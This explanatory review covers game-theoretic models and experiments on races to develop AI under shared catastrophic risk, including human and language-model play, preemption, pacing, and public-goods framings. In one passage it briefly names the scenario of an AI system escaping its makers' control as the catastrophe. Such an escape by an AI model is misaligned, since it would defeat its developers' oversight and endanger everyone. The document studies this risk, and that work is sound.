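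These limits apply when everyone competes with everyone else. Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated networks in which a few developers have very many connections and most have few. Unsafe development was much less common in these networks, but about as common as before in a grid of equally connected developers. A regulator might therefore achieve a lot by influencing the best-connected developers.

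However, the disaster in this model is a private loss, because it takes away only the gains of those who took risks.

### How people played the race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested this kind of race with people in an experiment reported in July 2026. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed it. In each round, both players earned 1 unit if they both chose Safe and 2 units if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was further along at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Players who tied received 50 each.

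A winner's chance of a setback was their group's maximum chance multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A setback took away everything they had earned in the race.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum was 60 percent or 90 percent, although the researchers had expected people to be more careful at 90. The researchers added a group with a 10 percent maximum after seeing the first results, and that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Participants' choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

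The higher maximum may have had so little effect because the payoffs made a single Unsafe choice very tempting in both groups. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. If one of them instead chose Unsafe just once, that player would win outright. With a 90 percent maximum, the chance of a setback would be only 10 percent, and the player would expect about 99 units. With a 60 percent maximum, the player would expect about 103 units.

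The opponent's last choice was a better predictor. When the two players were about level and the participant had just chosen Safe, the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose Unsafe, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, a result that was only just statistically significant. It was not significant in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, and the estimated effect changed direction if the participant had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers describe these findings as exploratory.

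Trailing players also had a simple reason to choose Unsafe. Losers couldn't suffer a setback, so a participant who expected to lose could choose Unsafe every round and earn more each time, with no risk unless they unexpectedly caught up. Some participants may have chosen Unsafe because they feared falling behind, but others may have noticed that it now carried little risk for them.

### How language models played it

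In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* compared these participants with seven language models playing the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

People's individual rates of choosing Unsafe covered almost the whole range, while each model's rates usually stayed within a narrow band, a difference the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk far more strongly than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

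The researchers also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which resembles the human result. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position. Instructions had a much larger effect than position. When the researchers told models to act as more or less risk-tolerant executives, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points from the most cautious role to the boldest.

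It's unclear how well any of the models understood the race. In a test of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 percent of the time. The other models may have done better, but a sensible-looking series of moves doesn't prove that a model was following the game. These results are a poor guide to what an AI company would do, even one that took advice from such a model.

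### What a test with a shared catastrophe would need

In both studies the loss is private, because a setback affects only players who win or tie. Players can't stay out of the race, and nobody outside it can be harmed.

To model a catastrophe that falls on everyone, both players would have to start with something valuable, such as 100 units each, that a setback would destroy no matter who caused it. Experiments in which a group pays to avert a common loss already put players' own money at risk in this way, but they don't include a race. Putting only the players' earnings from the race at risk would be too weak a deterrent. If one player chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds and wins, for example, the loser has earned only 8.6 units, so a 10 percent chance of losing them lowers the loser's expected earnings by less than 1 unit.

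A comparison group should play with the same starting money and probabilities, but each setback would hurt only the player who caused it. Any difference between the groups would then come from sharing the loss. Players in both groups should also be able to stay out of the race, giving up the prize but keeping their starting money unless a setback takes it.

The experimenters would have to decide whether only the winner's project was dangerous, whether the two players' risks added up, or whether those risks had a common cause. The choice could change the results considerably. Some groups could include a third person who made no decisions but could lose money, to test whether racers took less risk when a bystander was exposed.

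The experimenters could test the effect of falling behind by giving a randomly chosen player a head start. They should also let the loser's Unsafe choices cause a setback, so that taking risks could hurt a trailing player too. If trailing players still chose Unsafe more often than leaders, fear of losing would be a more convincing explanation than it is now.

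## Does a larger shared catastrophe deter racing?

Models differ on whether a larger shared catastrophe deters racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (released in December 2025, revised in May 2026), the finance researcher David Tan argues that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to go first. In the model that Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, a greater danger makes firms more willing to slow down, and enough of it rules out an all-out race. The results differ because an actor that holds back in Tan's model expects its rival to go ahead anyway, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model its restraint can make both of them safer.

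### Races to be first

Preemption means acting early only because a rival would otherwise act first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, show that when two firms can adopt a new technology, the threat of preemption leaves the leader no better off than the follower. But if going first brings only a small gain, the two can also wait and adopt together later. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, study a race to a finishing line for a prize only one player can win, and find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. When they added uncertainty about the technology in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader made more effort than the follower, and efforts rose as the gap narrowed. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*,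 find that a tiny head start can be enough to keep rivals out, depending on whether a firm that is behind can leap ahead. Newer models add a danger to all the competitors, which these older ones leave out.

### Why the size of the catastrophe cancels

In Tan's model, two states are developing artificial general intelligence, and the first to deploy it ends the race. Deployment costs c. With probability p the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, and otherwise the leader wins a prize V. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

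leader: (1 − p)V − pD − c

follower: −pD

A state faces the same expected loss from the catastrophe, pD, whether it leads or follows. The loss therefore cancels when the state compares the two, and leading is better if (1 − p)V > c.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, the prize is 100, the catastrophe costs each state 1,000, and deployment costs nothing. The leader expects 80 − 200 = −120 and the follower −200. If neither deployed, both would get 0. But a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy will deploy first, because it would rather lose 120 than 200. If the catastrophe cost 10,000 instead, the payoffs would be −1,920 and −2,000, and going first would still be better by 80.

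Tan uses "suicide region" for cases where a state deploys despite a negative expected value. If deployment costs 8, a state prefers leading to following when the prize is above 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is above 260. The suicide region therefore runs from 10 to 260. If the catastrophe were twice as damaging, it would run from 10 to 510.

The region grows with the size of the catastrophe because more deployments leave states worse off than if nobody had deployed. States don't deploy more often, since they still deploy at the same prize as before. A different mechanism leads to a similar outcome in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where firms race if the market is above a critical size, even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value.

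The probability of the catastrophe doesn't cancel completely, because a catastrophe would also deprive the leader of the prize. If p rose from 20 to 60 percent, the gain from going first would fall from 80 to 40, before the cost of deployment. This weakens Tan's prediction that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race. He expects it only to make the players think that D is larger, but it could also make them think that p is higher. If they thought p was 60 percent, a state whose deployment costs were 50 would no longer want to go first.

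The cancellation also requires both states' systems to be equally dangerous. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 15 percent chance of causing the catastrophe and its rival's has a 20 percent chance. Going first brings it an expected prize of 85 and reduces its expected loss from the catastrophe by 50. Tan calls this second gain the "saviour premium". It increases with D, so he concludes that the actors who fear a catastrophe most may be the most eager to race.

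The formula can also give the opposite result, although he doesn't pursue this. A state that put its own system's risk at 30 percent would gain 70 from the prize by going first but add 100 to its expected loss, so it would prefer to let its rival lead. A larger catastrophe would strengthen that preference.

### Why the two states don't simply wait

The best outcome in the example is for neither state to deploy, but Tan includes no payoff for it. He compares only leading and following, arguing that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is "the default".

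In his comparison with a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first gets 0, because the threat of retaliation keeps the peace. With the same numbers and no cost of attacking, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize were above 250, and this threshold rises with the damage. The same formula determines when a deployment has a positive expected value. The catastrophe deters a first strike but not a deployment only because a nuclear state that waits expects peace, while a state that waits in the AI race expects its rival to deploy.

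Suppose instead that each state chooses once, without knowing what the other will do, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. If both deploy, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects −160. This is a Stag Hunt, and a state does better to abstain if it thinks its rival is more than 25 percent likely to abstain. If the catastrophe's payoff is −10,000 instead of −1,000, that threshold falls to just over 2 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore makes restraint much easier in this game, even though going first is still 80 points better than going second.

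But the states in Tan's model choose when to deploy, which makes waiting less stable. Safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe by a constant proportion each period. If the research so far has reduced it to 20 percent, doubling the research time would reduce it to 4 percent. The leader would then expect a payoff of 56 and the follower −40, so both would be better off than if either had deployed at 20 percent.

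But each state still wants to lead. If both plan to deploy at the later date, each has an even chance of being first and an expected payoff of 8. A state that deployed slightly earlier would be certain to lead and would expect almost 56. Its rival can foresee this and plan to deploy a little earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, until there is no advantage in going first. If the prize stays at 100 and deployment costs 8, that point comes when the chance of a catastrophe is still 92 percent.

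So mutual waiting can fail even if neither state is committed to deploying from the beginning, because deployment will eventually be worthwhile and only one state can have the prize. If deployment never became worthwhile, both states could wait indefinitely.

A larger catastrophe can make waiting stable. If the prize is 100 and deployment costs nothing, deployment is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is below about 9 percent for a catastrophe that costs 1,000, or below 1 percent for one that costs 10,000. If safety research can never reduce the risk below 5 percent, waiting is unstable with the smaller catastrophe but stable with the larger one.

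The argument for deploying earlier and earlier also assumes that states can choose their timing very finely. If the only choices were an early date with a 20 percent risk and a later one with a 4 percent risk, deploying early would give −120 and waiting would give 8 on average, so neither state would deploy early.

### Two firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that earn profits throughout the race, with no single moment of deployment. The firms choose speeds from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Both firms face a hazard, the rate at which the disaster may occur, only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety research, and a second firm at the leader's level adds nothing to it.

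A firm can avoid the danger by pacing, which means developing at speed g so that its capability stays level with safety. Pacing is slower than racing, so the firm gives up some profit growth. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

The simplest case has a constant hazard, λ, whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Suppose the two firms are tied and exactly level with safety. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and they face no danger. With a discount rate of ρ, which measures how much less a firm values later profits, each unit of current profit is worth

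1/(ρ − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the disaster may end them at any moment. The hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, so each unit of current profit is worth

1/(ρ + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that each firm gives up when both slow down, and the left-hand side is the hazard they avoid.

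A firm gives up more when it slows down alone. If it is slightly ahead and its rival always races, it can remove the danger by pacing until the rival catches up. But the rival's progress reduces the leader's profits whether or not the leader slows down, so by pacing the leader gives up growth at rate (1 − g)α. It gains by slowing down alone only if λ exceeds this rate.

These two limits separate Fudenberg and Koh's three regions. The examples in the table use α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and ρ = 3, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.

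| Hazard | Example | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Racing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | Pacing |

The table covers equilibria in which the firms respond only to their current positions. For the last region, Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing is an equilibrium and that racing in every situation is not, but they don't rule out other equilibria. If the hazard rises as the leader gets further ahead, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

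In the middle region, a leading firm slows down only if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. Each unit of the leader's current profit is worth 0.3448 if it races from the start. If it paces until the rival catches up and both then race, the value is 0.3396. If both pace after the rival catches up, the model's formulas give about 0.370.

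The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it is wider when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits. Both limits fall when safety research is faster, because a firm then gives up less growth by pacing. If safety advances at a speed of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the limits in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

A greater danger can therefore lead to a safer outcome. Two tied firms race when the hazard is 0.2, and a disaster is eventually certain if they race forever. When the hazard is 1.5, they can pace without any danger. Similarly, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making a technology somewhat less risky led states to stop waiting.

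In this model, however, "greater danger" means a more likely disaster, whereas Tan varies how bad the catastrophe is. The disaster here always costs a firm its future profits and nothing else. If it cost the firms more than that, severity would matter here too. With a hazard of 0.2, an additional loss of about 0.9 times a firm's current profit per unit of time would be enough to make both firms prefer pacing to racing.

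### Firms that are already past the safe level

Pacing in this model doesn't always mean slowing down. If two tied firms have already gone beyond the safe level, the danger continues during a pause until safety catches up, so they pause only if that will happen soon enough. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.8, they pause if safety will catch up within about 0.10 units of time and race otherwise.

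The longest pause firms will accept rises with the hazard at first, to 0.23 at a hazard of 1.5 and 0.34 at a hazard of 5, but falls to 0.13 at a hazard of 50. At that level, a long pause would probably end in disaster before safety caught up, so firms prefer to earn what they can in the meantime. Greater danger therefore deters firms from going beyond the safe level, but it won't necessarily bring back firms that have already gone far beyond it.

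### When firms can remember what happened

Firms could also reward or punish each other for past behavior. Fudenberg and Koh therefore study all subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no firm can gain by changing its strategy, whatever has happened so far.

If the hazard is below the lower limit, permanent pacing is still impossible, because either firm could do better by racing, however its rival responded. Under one more condition, every such equilibrium that starts from a tie at the safe level is a permanent race. For a constant hazard, the condition is

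ρ + λ > (α² + β²)/(α − β).

This condition requires firms to be quite impatient. In the example with a hazard of 0.2, the left side is 3.2 and the right side is 5, so the result doesn't apply. The discount rate in that example is 3, and it would have to be above 4.8.

In the middle region, both firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium at these hazards. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper limit, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms would always do at least as well by pacing as by racing. Above that limit, the threat would not be credible, but firms don't need it to sustain pacing.

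The most profitable equilibrium for the firms isn't always the safest. If the hazard is constant in the middle region and ρ + λ is below α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing and both earn more than they would by pacing. They do this despite the danger because a firm's discounted profits rise during its own turn.

Fudenberg and Koh also find an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. The bound holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie at the safe level, if the discount rate is above α and safety advances at more than half the firms' maximum speed. Their reasoning is almost the reverse of Tan's. If one of two tied firms pauses, the other takes the lead and alone determines how dangerous the frontier becomes. A disaster would end the leader's profits too, so the leader has reason to avoid one, which also protects the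 firm that paused. This guarantees each firm a minimum payoff. An equilibrium in which disaster was too likely would give at least one firm less than that minimum, so it can't exist.

### What holding back changes

Shortly before this model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied two firms that can't restart once they stop, because they would have to rebuild their teams and infrastructure. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops. A firm that stops keeps earning profits from what it has built, but the danger continues until its rival stops too. The table compares the three models.

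| | One deployment ends the race | Firms can change speed | Stopping is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can't an actor undo? | Deployment | Past development | Stopping |
| Does the rival go ahead whatever the actor does? | Yes | Only if it follows a strategy of always racing | Only if it is a type that never stops |
| Can an actor see what its rival is doing? | The model leaves this out | Yes, or after a fixed lag in one version | Yes, or after a random delay in one version |
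| Does holding back alone reduce the danger? | No | Yes, if the actor is ahead | Not until the rival also stops |

The race in *Racing to Ruin* must end if each firm sees immediately when the other stops and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress. At some level of technology, each firm would stop if it knew that its rival would go no further. A firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes beyond it. But competition can still push them further than a monopolist would go.

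This reasoning fails if the rival takes too long to notice. Meanwhile, the firm that stopped loses profits and remains exposed to the danger. With a constant hazard λ of at least α, and profits that respond to capability as in the later model, stopping first is better than a permanent race if the average delay is below

(λ − (α − β))/(αρ).

With α = 2, β = 1 and ρ = 3, the detection delay has to be below 0.25 units of time for a hazard of 2.5, and below 0.67 for a hazard of 5. A greater hazard therefore makes up for slower detection. If the delay is longer, racing forever is an equilibrium in which disaster is eventually certain.

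Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm doubt whether its rival would ever stop. If a firm thinks its rival is very likely never to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. With a great deal of trust, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Tan's assumption that the rival will go ahead is the extreme case of no trust.

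People who argue against a pause often assume that rivals would keep going. *The Selfish Moratorium*, Roussel and colleagues' summary of their model, cites the American Enterprise Institute's claim that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This would be true if China kept going, but the claim leaves out the possibility that China would stop too.

An actor could also benefit from waiting because it can learn from its rival's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also delay to learn from rivals' experiments. Firms are more likely to rush if their technologies are similar. An actor can learn from a failure only if it survives, so this reason to wait applies more to smaller accidents than to a catastrophe that ends the race for everyone.

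### Which races fit the assumptions

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, distinguishes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The model with adjustable speeds fits the companies better. They earn money from each generation of systems, they can slow down and resume, and they can see what their rivals release. Their leaders have also said that they might hold back if their rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh report that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. These statements do not bind them, but they are some evidence that the rivals are not certain to go ahead.

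The fit isn't perfect. There are more than two companies, and competing companies fund much of the safety research, so its speed depends partly on the race. Companies can also hide their most capable systems until release, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

Tan's model fits the superpowers better if the first state to deploy would gain lasting control over the other and neither could reverse the deployment. It fits Conitzer's button for recursive self-improvement for the same reason. But it describes only the last decision. Before that, states may spend years building up their capabilities, and either could slow down. The other two models describe those years better if the states can observe each other well enough. But if the states expect the last decision to be a contest that only one of them can win, each also has a reason not to fall behind before then.

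Tan suggests that his result also applies to autonomous weapons and to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. This seems doubtful. States can withdraw weapons after deploying them, so the first deployment needn't end the race, and a laboratory that finishes second can still use published results. An accident could also happen at any laboratory, not just the most advanced one, so each laboratory adds to the danger by continuing, and a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to stop.

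## Is preventing the catastrophe a public-goods or a commons problem?

Economists studied harms that many actors cause and everyone suffers long before anyone modeled a race to advanced AI. They usually describe such a harm as either an overused commons or the lack of a public good that nobody wants to pay for, and people who write about AI often borrow these descriptions. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, Dasdan (2025) goes further than most by using a single mathematical structure to describe overgrazed pastures, unfunded public goods and the race to transformative AI. If he is right, what economists know about pastures should also apply to the race.

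A public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. Whiteside (2009), in a review of Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light warns every ship, including those whose owners paid nothing. A commons is also non-excludable, but it is rival. Anyone may graze animals on an open pasture, but the grass one cow eats is gone for the others.

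By these definitions, safety from a shared catastrophe is a public good. If no AI system escapes its makers' control, everyone is spared that danger, and one person's safety doesn't reduce another's. The danger from a racer's project is the opposite, a public bad. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) also defines a public bad, as something that nobody can avoid and that doesn't shrink when more people suffer it.

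The prize, however, is a private good, because the winner can keep it from the others. Pollution also combines a private gain with a shared harm, since a factory keeps its profits while everyone breathes its smoke. Wikipedia's *Tragedy of the commons* calls pollution a "negative commons", in which people put something harmful into a shared resource instead of taking something useful out.

### Free riders and herders

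In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why rational people contribute too little to things that benefit their whole group. Suppose ten shipowners can each give 1 toward a harbor light, and every unit given brings each of the ten a benefit of 0.3. An owner who gives pays 1 and gets back 0.3 from it, so giving leaves that owner 0.7 worse off whatever the others do. If all ten give, each pays 1 and receives 3, which is better for everyone than if nobody gives. But each owner would do better still by letting the other nine pay, which economists call free riding.

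*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal to a shared pasture. He would keep all the proceeds, which Hardin sets at nearly +1, but every herdsman would share the damage from overgrazing, so his own part is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, and then another, and the others reason the same way until they ruin the pasture. Hardin opens the essay with the nuclear arms race, quoting two scientists who had concluded that the dilemma of rising military power and falling security had "no technical solution".

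In Hardin's figures, an extra animal gains its owner about 1 and does total damage of 1, so the herdsmen as a group would roughly break even. The tragedy requires the damage to be larger than the gain. If an extra animal does total damage of 3, spread evenly over ten herdsmen, its owner nets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If all ten add an animal, each nets 1 − 3 = −2. These are the shipowners' numbers with the signs reversed. Barrett (1999) observes that in their simplest forms, international public-goods and commons problems both resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma.

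Suppose n users share a pasture, and each extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 but does total damage C, split equally among all users. A user gains by adding an animal if C/n < 1, but if everyone adds one, they all end up worse off when C > 1. So there is a tragedy of the commons when C is between 1 and n.

The same calculation works for a race in which the racers' risks add up. Each project does expected damage r to each actor, so it does nr in total to the n racers. Replacing C with nr gives a tragedy when r is between 1/n and 1. For two racers, the range is 1/2 to 1, where Conitzer's game was a Prisoner's Dilemma. For ten, it begins at 1/10.

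But a catastrophe does each person the same harm however many others are exposed to it, whereas damage to a pasture is divided among the herdsmen. If ten more herdsmen arrive and an extra animal still does damage of 3, its owner bears 0.15 instead of 0.3 and has even less reason to hold back. A racer whose project would do it more harm than the prize is worth (r > 1) would not choose to race if nobody else did, no matter how many others share the danger. Hardin's herdsman is never in this position, because one extra animal can't do him that much harm.

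### How users have governed a commons

Hardin's herdsmen have no rules and no way to make any, but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who made their own. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) includes examples of local communities that kept a shared resource from collapsing without regulation from above. According to Wikipedia, she received the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics for this work. In Dasdan's summary, communities could succeed if the group was small, the resource had clear boundaries, users could monitor one another, and penalties started low and rose with repeated offenses.

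In the herdsmen example, an extra animal brings its owner 0.7, so to deter him a fine has to be above 0.7 if the others always notice the animal, and above 1.4 if they notice only half the time. Clear boundaries keep strangers' cows from eating the grass the herdsmen save.

A race between a few laboratories or two governments meets the condition that the group be small. Graduated penalties suit such a race less well than they suit a resource that wears out slowly, where a herdsman caught twice has still done little harm. If an actor breaks an agreement by starting a project that could itself cause the catastrophe, a mild first penalty may come too late. Graduated penalties could still work against earlier steps that aren't yet dangerous, such as refusing an inspection.

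### Three ways to add up contributions

The harbor light depended on the owners' total contribution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes other ways contributions can combine. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level of the good for everyone. If five towns each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall, and four build to 5 meters but one builds to only 2, all five are protected only against water up to 2 meters. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for the same cure and one success is enough for all.

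Changing the rule alone can change the game. In this invented example, each of two actors can choose to be careful, which lowers its own payoff by 0.6, and full safety raises each actor's payoff by 1. Under the sum rule, each careful actor provides half of the safety.

| Rule | Both careful | Careful alone | Careless alone | Both careless | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
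| Weakest link | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | Stag Hunt |
| Best shot | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | Close to Chicken |

Under the weakest-link rule, an actor benefits from the other's care only if it is careful too, so it gains nothing by free riding. Under the best-shot rule, one careful actor is enough, and each would prefer that the other be the careful one. Hirshleifer therefore finds that groups provide too little of a good under all three rules, but that the shortfall tends to be much milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. He thinks this explains why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

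Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction in the laboratory and found strong support for it. But their players moved one after another. A Stag Hunt is difficult because each player doubts that the other will contribute, and a player who sees the other contribute has no reason for doubt. The result is therefore less encouraging for rivals who must choose without seeing each other's choice.

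### When one careless racer is enough

Safety is exactly a weakest-link good if the racers' risks have a common cause, because then abstaining achieves nothing unless everybody abstains. It is also a weakest-link good in *Racing to the Precipice* if the teams are equally capable, because the least careful team wins.

If the risks are independent, the weakest-link rule is still roughly right when one racer is much more careless than the rest. Suppose four laboratories each have a 1 percent risk of causing the catastrophe and a fifth has a 50 percent risk. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe is 48 percent, close to the 50 percent it would be if the fifth laboratory were the only one. Halving the fifth laboratory's risk would raise that chance by 24 percentage points, while eliminating the risk from one of the other four would raise it by only half a point.

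When the laboratories are about equally careful, the weakest-link rule is too optimistic, because every laboratory's care matters. For five laboratories, each with an independent 10 percent risk of causing the catastrophe, the rule gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding it, but the true chance is 59 percent.

Safety research resembles a best-shot good, because once one laboratory publishes a method for controlling a dangerous system, everyone can use it. Safety practice is different, because a single laboratory that ignores the method can still cause the disaster. Hirshleifer's theory therefore predicts that laboratories will be tempted to leave the research to others, even if each would gladly apply the results as long as its rivals did too.

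His optimism about weakest-link goods also depends on nobody gaining by being the weakest link, but a race rewards carelessness. Suppose the two actors in the table also compete for a prize. A careless actor beats a careful one, and otherwise each has an even chance. With a prize of 0.5, an actor gets 0.65 if both are careful and 0.5 if it alone is careless, so the game is still a Stag Hunt. With a prize of 1, those payoffs become 0.9 and 1, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The game changes at a prize of 0.8, where an actor gets the same payoff from being careless alone as from mutual care.

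### Restraint as a public good

Most public goods require somebody to do or pay for something. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) has a separate chapter on "mutual restraint", or what states should agree not to do. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, puts nuclear non-proliferation in a matching category. Countries provide this good through restraint, which many find hard because they have strong incentives to keep a nuclear deterrent.

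Abstaining from a race is a contribution of this kind. It needs no budget, but the actor gives up the prize. How many actors must take part in mutual restraint depends on the technology. Nuclear non-proliferation is valuable even though nine states have nuclear weapons, because the world is safer when the rest do not. But if any one developer could turn a technology into a catastrophe, a ban on it may be worth little unless every capable developer complies.

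Barrett's other examples also differ in how many countries must cooperate. In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) arranges them along a spectrum. A single country could build a system to deflect an asteroid, and would have reason to do so to protect itself. Eradicating polio takes every country. Slowing climate change falls in between, because Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make much difference.

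Barrett contrasts the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer, with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Once enough countries had signed the Montreal treaty, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. This made free riding costly and reassured signatories that others would join. Kyoto restricted only the 38 wealthiest countries and let more than 150 others free ride. Anomaly considers this explanation incomplete, because the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had cheap and effective substitutes, while cleaner energy was expensive. The objection matters for races because an actor that gives up a coolant can buy another one, but there may be no substitute for being first to build a technology that brings lasting power.

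Anomaly also accuses Barrett of stretching the idea of a public good to cover bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, even though many people don't regard these bans as benefits. Anyone who thinks the danger from advanced AI is small could object to a ban on it for the same reason, because they would lose the technology and, in their view, get almost nothing in return.

### The free driver

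Weitzman studies a case in which countries disagree about whether to use reflective particles in the upper atmosphere at all. The particles could cool the planet quickly, and Weitzman cites an estimated cost of about $8 billion a year, which a determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. The cooling might save one country's harvests but disrupt another's rainfall, and no country could opt out.

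In Weitzman's model, each nation has a preferred amount of this geoengineering. Any nation can add particles at no cost, and none can remove what another has added, so the nation that wants the most decides for everyone. If five nations prefer amounts of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the world gets 10. Weitzman calls the fifth nation a "free driver". A free driver gives the world too much of something cheap, which is the opposite of the free-rider problem, where too little is provided of something expensive.

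Weitzman assumes that too much geoengineering is worse than too little, and suggests counting each unit of excess three times as heavily as each unit of shortage. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and five nations of equal size, the total loss is 25.5 at an amount of 10 and reaches its minimum of 3.75 at an amount of 1. He proves that voting can produce this best amount if any increase requires a three-quarters majority. Four of the five nations would vote to go from 0 to 1, but only three would vote to go from 1 to 2, so the amount stays at 1. Weitzman admits that his proposal is almost surely naive, since countries have rarely accepted votes of this kind as binding.

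A free driver is the weakest link in everyone's restraint, because the largest amount of action is the smallest amount of restraint. Their incentives are very different, though. A town with a low stretch of sea wall gets flooded along with the others. The free driver gets exactly what it wants, so a promise from the others to hold back gives it no reason to change course. (A similar problem, the unilateralist's curse, arises when actors share the same goals but estimate the danger differently.)

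An AI developer resembles a free driver if it thinks the danger is small enough to justify going ahead alone. Only a few could do this now, because building the most advanced systems is far too expensive for most companies and countries. Many more could if the cost fell, or if a developer released a dangerous system that anyone could copy and modify. A race also gives a developer a reason to hurry that the nations in Weitzman's model lack. It doesn't matter to them who adds the particles, so each would be happy to let another nation do it.

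### Race, commons and public good side by side

The table compares a race with an ordinary commons and with two kinds of public good. "Restraint" here includes contributing to the good.

| | Commons | Public good: sum | Public good: weakest link | Race with a shared catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does one actor's restraint buy? | A little more of the resource, which others may take | A fixed benefit for everyone | Nothing unless everyone else also contributes | Anything from no reduction in risk to the full risk of its own project |
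| Does others' restraint make one's own more worthwhile? | No, and often less | No, and less if the good is already plentiful | Yes | It can go either way |
| Is there a prize for being first? | Only if the resource is running out | No | No | Yes |
| How many defectors are enough for ruin? | Many | Many | One | Possibly one |

When others hold back in a commons, an actor often has less reason to do the same, because an extra cow does little harm to a pasture that has had time to recover. When rivals hold back in a race, however, an actor's own project adds more risk, but the actor is also more likely to win the prize if it races.

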